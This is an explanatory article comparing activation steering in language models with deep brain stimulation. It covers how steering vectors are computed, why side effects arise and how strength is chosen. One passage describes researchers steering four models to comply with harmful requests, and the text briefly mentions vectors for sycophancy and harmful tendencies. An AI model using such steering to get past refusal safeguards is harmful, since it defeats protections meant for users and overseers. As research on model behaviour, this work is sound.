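# Off-target effects and identity drift in activation steering, assessed against the clinical record of deep brain stimulation

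## How activation steering and deep brain stimulation work

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats patients by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, most often to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Both are used to produce a particular change, the target effect, but may also cause other changes, called off-target effects, which can be harmful or welcome. Identity drift is an off-target effect that changes the traits, values or self-description by which others recognise a patient or a model as the same.

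Steering matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because it can weaken an unwanted behaviour without retraining the model. Researchers have studied steering for only a few years, whereas DBS entered mainstream practice in the 1980s. The DBS record can help researchers decide what to look for in steered models and how to look for it, but effects in patients are not evidence about models.

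### Steering a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector, so a running total for each token, called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last, where the model predicts the next token. Every layer takes its input from this stream, so a change at layer 15 reaches every layer from 16 onwards.

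Most people change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Some early methods had to run a new optimisation for every steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a method they called activation addition, which computes the vector by subtraction instead. They ran a model on the word "Love" and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, did the same for "Hate", and took the difference. They then multiplied the difference by a number, usually below 15, and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever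 seen". With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

A vector for weddings had a similarly large effect in GPT-2-XL, an older model whose residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token. When the researchers applied the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

A vector computed from a single pair of words, such as "Love" and "Hate", includes every difference between them, not only sentiment, so researchers now usually average over many texts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the standard method, called contrastive activation addition or "difference in means". Researchers take two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at the last token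 of each prompt, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which uses steering to imitate the language disorder aphasia, instead uses transcripts of patients and control speakers and averages over all the tokens in each transcript.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models on four families of tasks, holding the intervention itself fixed and varying only the texts and token positions used to compute the steering vector. Steering success changed substantially. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour, and the mere presence of the behaviour in the text did not explain which vectors worked. Two vectors labelled "honesty" may therefore be rather different interventions.

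A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers per token instead of thousands. The target prompts average (4, 5) and the contrasting prompts (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a steering vector of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). The first basic operation is addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream for one token and α is the steering strength. If h = (2, 1) and α = 5, the new state is (5, 5). The state's component along v, given by its dot product with v, rises from 2 to 7, while the component perpendicular to v does not change. A negative α moves the state in the opposite direction.

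Using α = 5 with this vector gives the same push as using α = 1 with the undivided difference (3, 4). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales its vector to length one, while *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* does not. Readers therefore need to know how each paper scaled its vector before comparing strengths between papers.

The second operation removes a direction:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

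For the same h, v·h is 2, and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. This form of removal has no strength setting. It changes each token's state in proportion to that state's component along v, whereas addition shifts every token's state by the same amount wherever it is applied. If ordinary text has a large component along v, setting that component to zero moves the state far from its usual value. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that governs which language a model answers in, addresses this by removing only the deviation from an average state, so that every token ends with the average component along v.

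Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations into a large set of features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the activations from those. Google PAIR explains that the aim is to separate concepts that the model's activations mix together. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and adding that direction to the activations pushes the model towards the feature's concept.

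An instructional video, *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, shows the effect of steering with an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. When the speaker asked for business ideas, the answers moved towards food and bakeries at a strength of 4, and towards wine and travel at 8. At 8, steering also changed how the model described itself. When asked who it was, it began "I'm a large metal structure" instead of "I'm a large language model", as it had without steering. At much higher strengths the output turns to gibberish, so choosing the strength is also a problem.

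### Stimulating a brain

DBS grew out of surgery that treated Parkinson's disease by destroying small areas of brain tissue. Surgeons had performed over 25,000 of these operations by 1968, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Frey, Cagle and colleagues, 2022). Surgical teams first used electrical stimulation to find the right spot, and noticed that the stimulation itself changed the symptoms. Later studies found that stimulation had fewer permanent side effects than destroying tissue, and surgeons shifted to stimulation. Steering researchers often call the removal of a direction "ablation", the surgeons' word for the older method. But the removal is more like stimulation, because the direction comes back as soon as the researcher switches the code off.

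In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon guides a lead, a thin insulated rod about 1.3 millimetres across, into a target deep in the brain. The most common target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small structure on each side of the brain. A conventional lead has four ring-shaped metal contacts near its tip, each 1.5 millimetres long. A cable under the skin connects the lead to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest or abdomen. The generator weighs about 40 to 67 grams, and a clinician adjusts it from outside the body.

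The clinician sets the dose by choosing the amplitude, width and frequency of the pulses and which contacts carry the current. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, commonly 1 to 3.5 volts according to *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity*, though many newer devices regulate current instead of voltage. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, traditionally 60 to 90 millionths of a second. Frequency is the number of pulses per second, traditionally 130. Frey and colleagues explain that programming often starts with amplitude, and that a higher amplitude reaches more tissue and brings more benefit until the current spreads to neighbours such as the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres beside the STN, and causes side effects. Some newer leads have contacts divided into segments, which direct the current to one side. Engineers also call this steering, but it is unrelated to steering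 vectors.

Changing the frequency of deep brain stimulation can reverse its effect. In early operations on patients with tremor, stimulation at 5 to 10 pulses per second made the symptoms worse, and stimulation at 50 to 100 relieved them. Steering strength, by comparison, is set by a single number, α, although the effect also depends on the choice of layer and token positions.

The US regulator approved DBS for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002 (Shah-Zamora, Mahajan and Sarva, 2026, *A Reflection on Movement Disorders Fellowship Training in Deep Brain Stimulation*). It approved DBS for epilepsy in 2018. It allows DBS for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, and for obsessive-compulsive disorder under a humanitarian device exemption, a route for rare conditions that requires less proof of benefit. Randomised trials have not yet shown consistent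 efficacy in treatment-resistant depression, according to *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area*.

Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that 300,000 or more devices have been implanted so far. The number of patients may be smaller, because early generators could drive only one lead and a patient with leads on both sides needed two. Most of the clinical record concerns movement disorders. *Impedance Problems and Their Causes* covers 601 patients at one centre, of whom 337 had Parkinson's disease, 194 had tremor and 70 had dystonia. When such patients report a change in mood or character, it is nearly always unintended.

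### Likenesses and differences

Deep brain stimulation and activation steering are both local, but in different senses. An electrode acts on the tissue around it, so its side effects come from nearby structures. A steering vector acts at one or more layers, where it can shift all the numbers of the residual stream at once, and it disturbs whatever else the model encodes in a similar direction. Surgeons know from anatomy which structures border the subthalamic nucleus (STN), but no comparable atlas of directions exists for a language model. The clinical list of side effects therefore doesn't apply to steering, though researchers can still ask what lies close to the target.

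Both also have an adjustable dose and an off switch. The clearest evidence that DBS is reversible comes from batteries running down. Frey and colleagues note that symptoms can then return suddenly, and that in dystonia the rebound can be an emergency. The reversal is not complete, however. *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity* links DBS to long-term plasticity, meaning lasting changes in how nerve cells connect and respond, so the brain may remain changed after years of stimulation. The operation also carries risks that switching off the device cannot undo. *The effect of fornix deep brain stimulation in brain diseases* reports bleeding in the brain in 1 to 2% of patients.

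Steering, by contrast, does not change a model's weights, so it does not affect new conversations started after it stops. Within the same conversation, however, the text the model wrote under steering stays in its context and continues to influence what it writes next.

In both fields, people learn what an intervention does mainly by observing behaviour. Clinicians cannot determine exactly which tissue the current activates, so they estimate it with models. These models usually assume that brain tissue conducts equally well in all directions, which it does not. Clinicians judge the outcome by symptoms, and rigidity is a convenient one because it responds quickly. Steering researchers know exactly what they changed, but they also have to examine the output to learn the effect. Two experts labelled the steered answers for *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, and *From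 Behavior to Mechanism* relies on an automated judging procedure. Even with full access to a model's internal values, no one can yet predict all the effects of changing them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works, and the mechanism of deep brain stimulation is not fully understood either.

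Most of these differences make models easier to study than patients. A DBS patient has a disease that often progresses and takes medication that doctors adjust after surgery, so if the patient's mood changes in the following months, the current is only one possible cause. A model has no disease and no operation to recover from, and a researcher can run identical copies of it with and without steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* makes this comparison with the model always picking the most probable next token, which removes chance, so that differences between outputs can be attributed to α. The researchers also reran every prompt at α = 0 to catch differences caused by the software rather than the vector. *Steering the Language Axis* adds a control that no ethics board would allow in patients: it pushes the model equally hard in random directions to see whether any large disturbance would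 have the same effect.

Patients also differ in ways that can reverse the effect of stimulation. Fleeting and colleagues report work by Michael Fox's team on 61 patients with Parkinson's disease and 46 with Alzheimer's disease. In both diseases, stimulation at sites connected to the same memory circuit was associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and improvement in those over 65. Copies of one model do not vary like this, but different models may not even have the same number of layers or vector length, so a result from one is a weaker guide to another than the word "replication" might suggest.

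A patient who feels like a different person is having an experience, and that experience counts in deciding whether a treatment is worthwhile. There is no settled view on whether language models experience anything. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what steering did, because the steered model produces them. Patients' reports have a milder version of this problem, since they come from the brain that the electrode is stimulating.

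### Earlier comparisons

Several people have likened steering to brain stimulation, mostly in passing. The speaker in the video on the Eiffel Tower model calls the two "loosely analogous" and compares the electrode to a hook, a few lines of code that run each time a chosen layer has run. The speaker refers to DBS only by mentioning Parkinson's disease, and adds that neurostimulation "obviously does not modify the brain", which is too strong given the evidence of plasticity.

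Others compare interventions on models with laboratory neuroscience, where researchers stimulate neurons to find out what they do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares interventions on a model's internals with optogenetics, a technique that controls genetically targeted neurons with light. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to add a concept to a model's activations and then asks the model about its internal state. Laserson, in *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, compares that procedure with the neuroscientist William Newsome's experiments on monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When Newsome stimulated neurons tuned to rightward motion, the monkeys' choices shifted to the right even if the dots moved left. These parallels are useful for studying whether an internal state causes a behaviour, but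 they offer little help with side effects that take months to appear.

*Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, makes the comparison in the opposite direction, using a steered language model as a stand-in for a human brain connected to an AI implant. Badly matched steering lowered the model's performance by more than well-matched steering raised it, and the work infers from this that the risks of such implants may exceed their benefits. That inference holds only if the language model is a good stand-in for the brain, which the experiment cannot establish.

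In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited four reported parallels between language models and brains across 17 models. They found that one apparent pattern was an artifact of an uncalibrated procedure. After they scaled the intervention to the size of each model's residual stream and chose its strength on separate data, concept steering still had a significant effect in models of every size, but they found no significant trend with size across the Qwen3 family. They argue that the field has plenty of phenomena but too few comparable measurements and adequate controls.

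## Theory: why changing one behaviour changes others

The simplest explanation for off-target effects is that a model encodes two behaviours in overlapping directions, so steering along one also changes the other. Overlap is only part of the explanation, because steering also changes the length of the activation and can take it outside the range the later layers were trained on. Those layers then transform the change before it reaches the output. Each of these causes predicts a different pattern of side effects.

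### Overlapping directions

Researchers can measure how strongly a model's state expresses a behaviour by taking the dot product of the state with that behaviour's direction. Suppose direction A is (1, 0) and direction B is about (0.3, 0.95). Both have length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Steering the model by adding 8 units along A raises the reading for A by 8 and the reading for B by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. If the cosine were zero, the reading for B would not change, and if it were negative, the reading would fall.

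*ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a way to steer several behaviours at once, reports cosines of this size, with 0.46 between a casual and an empathetic tone and −0.45 between a concise and an expert one. By the same arithmetic, adding 8 units of concision would remove 3.6 units of expertise.

Some overlap may be inherent in the behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxicity and sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative too. Overlap can also come from the examples that researchers use to compute the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) examined vectors for warmth and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them). The researchers had designed each example to show only one of the two traits, but hardly any of the examples turned out warm without being sycophantic.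 The remedy is to use better examples, because adjusting the geometry of the vectors can do little about this kind of overlap.

If overlap were the only cause of side effects, they would be symmetric. Adding 8 units along B would raise A by 2.4, just as adding 8 units along A raised B by 2.4, because the cosine is the same either way. The ratio of side effect to target effect would also be the same at every steering strength, and removing the overlap from the steering vector would eliminate the side effects.

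The evidence contradicts the first and last of these predictions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that side effects are often asymmetric, and that cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of their variation. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested removal by taking one behaviour's vector and subtracting, at each layer, its component along a second behaviour's direction, which left the two at right angles. The corrected vector still produced its target behaviour, but could also still produce the second, at rates of up to 80%.

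In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) examined steering vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits. Ong and colleagues note that making the vectors orthogonal did not eliminate the interference there either. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the behaviours changed together even though the five vectors were nearly orthogonal from the start. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, so moving 8 units along one would produce a shift of only 0.7 units along the other.

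### Activation length and the trained range

Adding a vector usually changes the length of the state as well as its direction. In the toy case from the previous section, steering moved the state from (2, 1) to (5, 5), so its length grew from 2.2 to 7.1, while the part perpendicular to the steering vector kept its length of 1. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that current models rescale the state before each attention and feed-forward block, a step called normalisation. When the toy state is rescaled to length one, the perpendicular part has a length of 0.14 with steering, compared with 0.45 without it. Steering can therefore weaken information that doesn't overlap with the steering vector, in this case by about two thirds.

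Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens when the strength keeps growing. The model's predictions depend on the normalised version of

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) stands for everything that the later layers add in response to steering. Because those layers normalise their input, R(α) stays within bounds, while αv grows without limit. At a very large α, the steering vector swamps the rest, and the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt. At the other extreme, they proved for a simplified model that the average prediction error grows with the square of α. A small push therefore costs little, but no push is free.

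Output can deteriorate long before the prompt stops mattering. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this by assuming that a layer's activations normally stay within a small region of the space, and that later layers decode a state less reliably the further it lies from that region. They model the reliability at strength m as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered state comes closest to the usual region, L sets how far a push can go before reliability falls, and p sets how steeply it falls. The pull towards the target concept follows a straight line multiplied by D(m), so it rises at first and then levels off or collapses. General output quality follows D(m) alone. Across two models and several methods, the curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is weaker support for the formula than it sounds,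 because separate constants for positive and negative strengths give the target-concept curve nine adjustable numbers, and other smooth curves might fit equally well.

A more direct test is to move steered activations back towards their usual range and see whether the text improves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) did this with a separate network trained on ordinary activations. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the target concept. The paper also reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself, so effective steering may routinely push activations outside their usual range.

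Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length, first testing which of the two carries a concept. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On one sentiment dataset, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 92.5% of the time with the full activations, 92.4% with all activations scaled to the same length, and 53.4%, close to chance, with the length alone. The pattern held for the other models and concepts, so the concepts lie almost entirely in the angle.

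They then steered with a formula that sets angle and length independently:

h′ = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here r is the original length of the state, v is the steering vector scaled to length one, and u is the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to v. The required cosine between the new state and v is γ, and β multiplies the length. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives their averages, with perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and the gain on the target task in percentage points.

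| Required cosine γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Target gain, original length | Target gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At the largest angle, making the state 20% longer cut perplexity by almost half and changed the target effect only slightly. But perplexity was still 83.5 times the normal level, high enough that the text was ruined, so most of the damage comes from the angle. Even raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 was not worthwhile, because it added about one point to the target effect and roughly quadrupled perplexity.

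Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because β stretches both parts of the state equally and normalisation passes only their proportions to the next block. A longer state may instead help because whatever later blocks add in response to the steering is then smaller relative to the state. The usual α is a crude control because it sets angle and length together, and the same α rotates a short state more than a long one.

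### COAST: steering with the least disturbance

The same experiments suggest that disturbing some directions raises perplexity more than disturbing others. Aparin and Gaintseva kept γ and the length fixed and rotated the rest of the state by about 11 degrees. In a small number of runs, this raised perplexity by 15 to 21% for random directions and by 32 to 43% for directions in which activations vary a lot.

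Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, built a method called COAST around this unevenness. It looks for the new state that has a required alignment with the target direction and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let h be the original state, d the target direction and x the new state, all of length one. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the reading for that feature by f·(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging it over all other features gives the expected damage:

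E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

COAST minimises this quantity while keeping x at length one and d·x equal to the required cosine c. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so COAST estimates Σ from the model's activations on reference text. Disturbing directions the model uses heavily on this text therefore increases the quantity more.

If changes of the same size do equal damage in every direction, the best solution is to rotate h directly towards d until the cosine reaches c, a method known as Slerp. Otherwise, there is no simple formula for the best solution. COAST starts from the Slerp solution and moves in small steps towards lower damage, keeping both conditions met at every step.

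For example, let the original state be (0, 0.8, 0.6), the target direction be the first coordinate, and c be 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which shrinks the other two coordinates in proportion. Now suppose that disturbing the second coordinate does nine times as much damage as disturbing the third. The best state is then about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33). It changes the second coordinate less than slerp does and the third more, which reduces the weighted damage to the two from 0.24 to 0.12.

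The gains in real models have been less clear. The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured how this affected their accuracy on six small benchmarks. At equal success in steering, COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over plain addition. Most of that advantage seems to come from rotating the state instead of adding to it, because Slerp, which also rotates the state, nearly tied with COAST. COAST's largest lead over Slerp in steering success was 54.8% to 52.7%, and on one model it did slightly worse. Their average accuracy never differed by more than about a third of a percentage point.

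In one model, Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as their damage measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of disturbance and also lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore does not show that Σ identifies the right directions to protect.

### What later layers do to the push

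COAST measures the disturbance at the layer it steers, but later layers can amplify it. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering rotated the last token's hidden state by about 12 degrees at the steered layer and by more than 40 degrees at the final one. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes in angle with changes in length that started at the same size. By the final layer, the changes in angle had grown 24.8-fold and the changes in length 7.8-fold. One likely reason is that normalisation removes part of a change in length, while attention responds to angles.

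Later layers also change the direction of the shift that steering produces. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, found that the shift was almost uniform one layer later, with cosines of at least 0.8, and became less aligned in subsequent layers. Steering at an early layer did not simply reproduce the effect of steering at a later one.

A model's output is also far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in which a small change to the steering vector alters the response most sharply. The vector's components along these directions made up only 1 to 5% of its squared length. Steering with these components alone moved the behaviour the wrong way in 53 to 100% of cases. Removing them left a vector whose cosine with the original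 was above 0.974. Two vectors can therefore have a cosine close to 1 and still differ in the components that affect the output most, which is another reason why overlap predicts side effects poorly.

Later layers do not always amplify a change. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. When the researchers altered the model's internal estimate of its progress through these steps at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change, and only extreme values persisted.

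Ong and colleagues turned the role of the later layers into a forecast. They represent the effect of those layers by a matrix W, which carries a push from the steered layer to a layer four or five further on. There, a probe r detects each behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Under this formula, steering along one direction can affect a second differently from how steering along the second affects the first. Suppose that directions A and B from the first example, whose cosine is 0.3, also serve as probes, and that the later layers subtract the second coordinate from the first, so that (x, y) becomes (x − y, y). Eight units along A pass through unchanged and raise B by 2.4, as before. Eight units along B change from (2.4, 7.6) to (−5.2, 7.6) and lower A by 5.2.

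The researchers estimated W and the probes from ordinary text, without steering the model. For the side effects they predicted would be largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Their ranking of all the side effects of a new steering vector was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking. Cosine similarity achieved 0.14 to 0.28, while repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91. Replacing W with the shift that steering actually caused improved the predictions only modestly, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the probes.

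### Current spread and connected circuits

Clinicians have a similar first explanation for the side effects of deep brain stimulation, which is that current spreads beyond the target tissue. The subthalamic nucleus (STN) is only about a centimetre long. Anatomists usually divide it into a motor part, an associative part (thought and planning) and a limbic part (emotion and motivation). These parts lie within millimetres of one another and have no sharp borders, so current intended for the motor part can reach the other two. Clinicians often attribute hypomania after surgery to stimulation of the limbic part.

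Each part of the STN also connects to wider circuits, so the exact position of the stimulation matters even for movement. According to Fleeting and colleagues, freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step forward, persists or first appears after STN surgery in up to a third of patients. Directing current at the centre of the nucleus helped patients start walking and keep their balance more than directing it at the rear or sending it out in all directions. Stimulating the centre acts more strongly on pathways that link the STN to areas of the cortex and midbrain involved in walking.

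The circuit an electrode is connected to does not determine the outcome by itself. Michael Fox's team found that the effect of connection to the memory circuit reversed with age. Connection was associated with decline in Parkinson's disease, where the electrodes were in the STN, and with improvement in Alzheimer's disease, where they were in the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. The patients' age explained this difference, rather than their diagnosis.

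The team has found a similar reversal in depression. When electrodes connected to a circuit linked to depression, patients without prior depression became depressed, and those with severe depression improved. Fleeting and colleagues call this result preliminary and give no sample size. Both findings are associations, since surgeons did not assign electrode sites at random.

Overlap alone could not produce such a reversal in a model, because eight units along A raise B by 2.4 whatever the prompt. But normalisation and the later layers make the effect depend on the model's state when steering is applied, and Azizi and colleagues report that standard steering vectors push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Fox's findings suggest that researchers could group prompts by how strongly the unsteered model shows a behaviour and check whether the side effect changes sign between groups, since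 an average over all prompts could hide opposite effects.

Current spread in deep brain stimulation depends on dose differently from overlap between steering directions. A higher amplitude brings new tissue within reach of the current, so a low amplitude can spare a neighbouring structure altogether. Two steering directions with a cosine of 0.3 overlap by the same proportion at any strength, so lowering α shrinks the side effect and the target effect together. If steering has a therapeutic window, something other than overlap must create it. To reduce side effects, a surgeon can move the lead or redirect the current but cannot change what lies beside the target, whereas a steering researcher can choose new examples and compute a different direction.

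## Dose-finding studies and the loss of coherence

A therapeutic window has a lower limit, where the target effect begins, and an upper limit, where side effects become unacceptable. Clinicians who programme DBS look for both limits in each patient by raising the amplitude in small steps. Steering researchers raise the steering strength in much the same way. The most visible upper limit is the point where the output loses coherence and becomes garbled, repetitive or irrelevant to the prompt.

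### How clinicians set the dose

Programming usually starts with a monopolar review, in which the clinician tests the lead's contacts one at a time. "Monopolar" means current flows between one contact in the brain and the metal case of the pulse generator, so it spreads about equally in all directions. The clinician keeps the pulse width and frequency fixed and changes only the amplitude.

*Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts* describes how to measure the therapeutic window. A neurologist raises the amplitude in steps of 0.5 or 1 milliampere (mA) and records the benefits and side effects at each step. The lowest amplitude that gives a sustained benefit is the therapeutic threshold. The neurologist keeps raising the amplitude until the patient cannot tolerate any more, which marks the side-effect threshold, or until the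 amplitude reaches a safety limit of 5 or 6 mA. The width of the therapeutic window is the difference between the two thresholds.

The neurologist chooses the contact with the widest therapeutic window, which may not be the one that works at the lowest amplitude. Suppose one contact helps from 1 mA and causes slurred speech at 2.5 mA, while another helps from 1.5 mA and causes no side effects until 4 mA. The second contact needs more current, but its window is 2.5 mA wide instead of 1.5 mA, which leaves more room for later adjustment.

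When clinicians adjust deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, they judge benefit mainly by bending and straightening the patient's wrist to feel how stiff it is. Rigidity responds quickly and depends less than other signs on fatigue or cooperation, according to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*. The side effects during these sessions are also mostly physical, such as involuntary movements, speech problems and muscle contractions.

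Clinics differ over where in the window to set the amplitude. In *Reduced Programming Time and Strong Symptom Control Even in Chronic Course*, an expert narrowed down the thresholds in steps of 0.1 mA, and the team set the amplitude 0.5 mA below the side-effect threshold, near the top of the window. *Fundamentals of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in clinical practice* (Moscovich, de Aquino and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends starting low and raising the amplitude over the following weeks. *Outcomes from deep brain stimulation targeting subthalamic nucleus and caudal zona incerta* accepted a single contact only if side effects began at least 1.5 volts above the level that gave benefit, or did not appear at all up to 6 volts. If no contact passed, the team tried two or three together, which changes the shape of the electric field.

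The first review can give misleading results, because inserting the lead disturbs the surrounding tissue for up to two months. Moscovich and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to wait four to eight weeks before starting. Other centres start within days and repeat the test later. The centre in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* switched stimulation on five to seven days after surgery, and clinicians then adjusted the amplitude and medication for several weeks. They repeated the contact test at three months, after patients had gone overnight without medication, and made further adjustments at six and twelve months. Between visits, patients could usually change the amplitude within set limits.

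Moscovich and colleagues note that there is no universal guideline for this, although most expert centres follow their own standard procedure. They also advise keeping patients in the clinic after the first session until their usual medication has taken full effect, because stimulation and medication together can cause severe involuntary movements that do not appear when the clinician tests stimulation alone.

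### Two targets, two doses

A dose that suits one part of the brain may be far too high for another. *A Randomized Trial Directly Comparing Ventral Capsule and Anteromedial Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation* (Tyagi, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2019) showed this in six patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that had not responded to medication or therapy. Surgeons implanted leads in each patient at both the front inner part of the STN and the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area of nerve fibres and adjoining grey matter.

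Each patient received 12 weeks of stimulation at one target and 12 weeks at the other, in random order. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which target was active. Each phase began with two weeks in hospital, where clinicians tested every contact at up to 4 volts in the STN and up to 8 volts in the capsule. They recorded the voltages at which good and bad effects began, then adjusted the settings daily using the patient's reports and ratings of anxiety and hypomania.

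Stimulation at either target reduced symptoms. On a 40-point severity scale, the average score fell from 36.2 before surgery to 19.8 with STN stimulation and 17.0 with capsule stimulation, which was not a significant difference between targets. The average amplitude was 1.56 volts in the STN and 5.85 volts in the capsule, almost four times as much. The capsule's average dose was above the highest voltage the clinicians were willing to test in the STN.

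The evidence that the targets worked equally well is weaker than the evidence that they differed in dose. Five of the six patients met the usual standard for a response with capsule stimulation, but only three did with STN stimulation. One patient became so distressed during the STN phase that clinicians cut it short. Beyond the main symptoms, capsule stimulation improved mood more, while only STN stimulation improved cognitive flexibility, measured as the ability to switch to a new rule in a computer task.

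The most common side effect was hypomania, which appeared within hours of an adjustment. It occurred twice with each target alone and three times when both were active, and another adjustment usually relieved it. One patient had longer-lasting symptoms, including racing thoughts and urges to steal, and needed repeated hospital admissions. Testing each contact for seconds or minutes can easily miss effects like these, so finding the dose also requires review over the following weeks.

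Steering strengths do not carry over between layers or models either. Vu and Nguyen point out that activations grow steeply in length from layer to layer, so the same α shifts them proportionally much less in a late layer than in an early one. Differences between models are larger still. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) estimates that steering in ordinary chat reached half its full effect at a strength of about 5 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B.

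### Raising the strength in language models

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ran one of the broadest strength sweeps, covering 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These included formatting habits such as double spacing, personality traits, harmful tendencies, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or a neutral style. They combined each prompt with 20 questions and computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 15.

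They then steered the model at strengths from 1 to 20. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score typically rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths.

Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when the researchers instead asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so they do not show how much a well-chosen strength would reduce coherence.

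Steering worked better for some types of behaviour than for others. The table gives the average trait scores for the four types with reported figures.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
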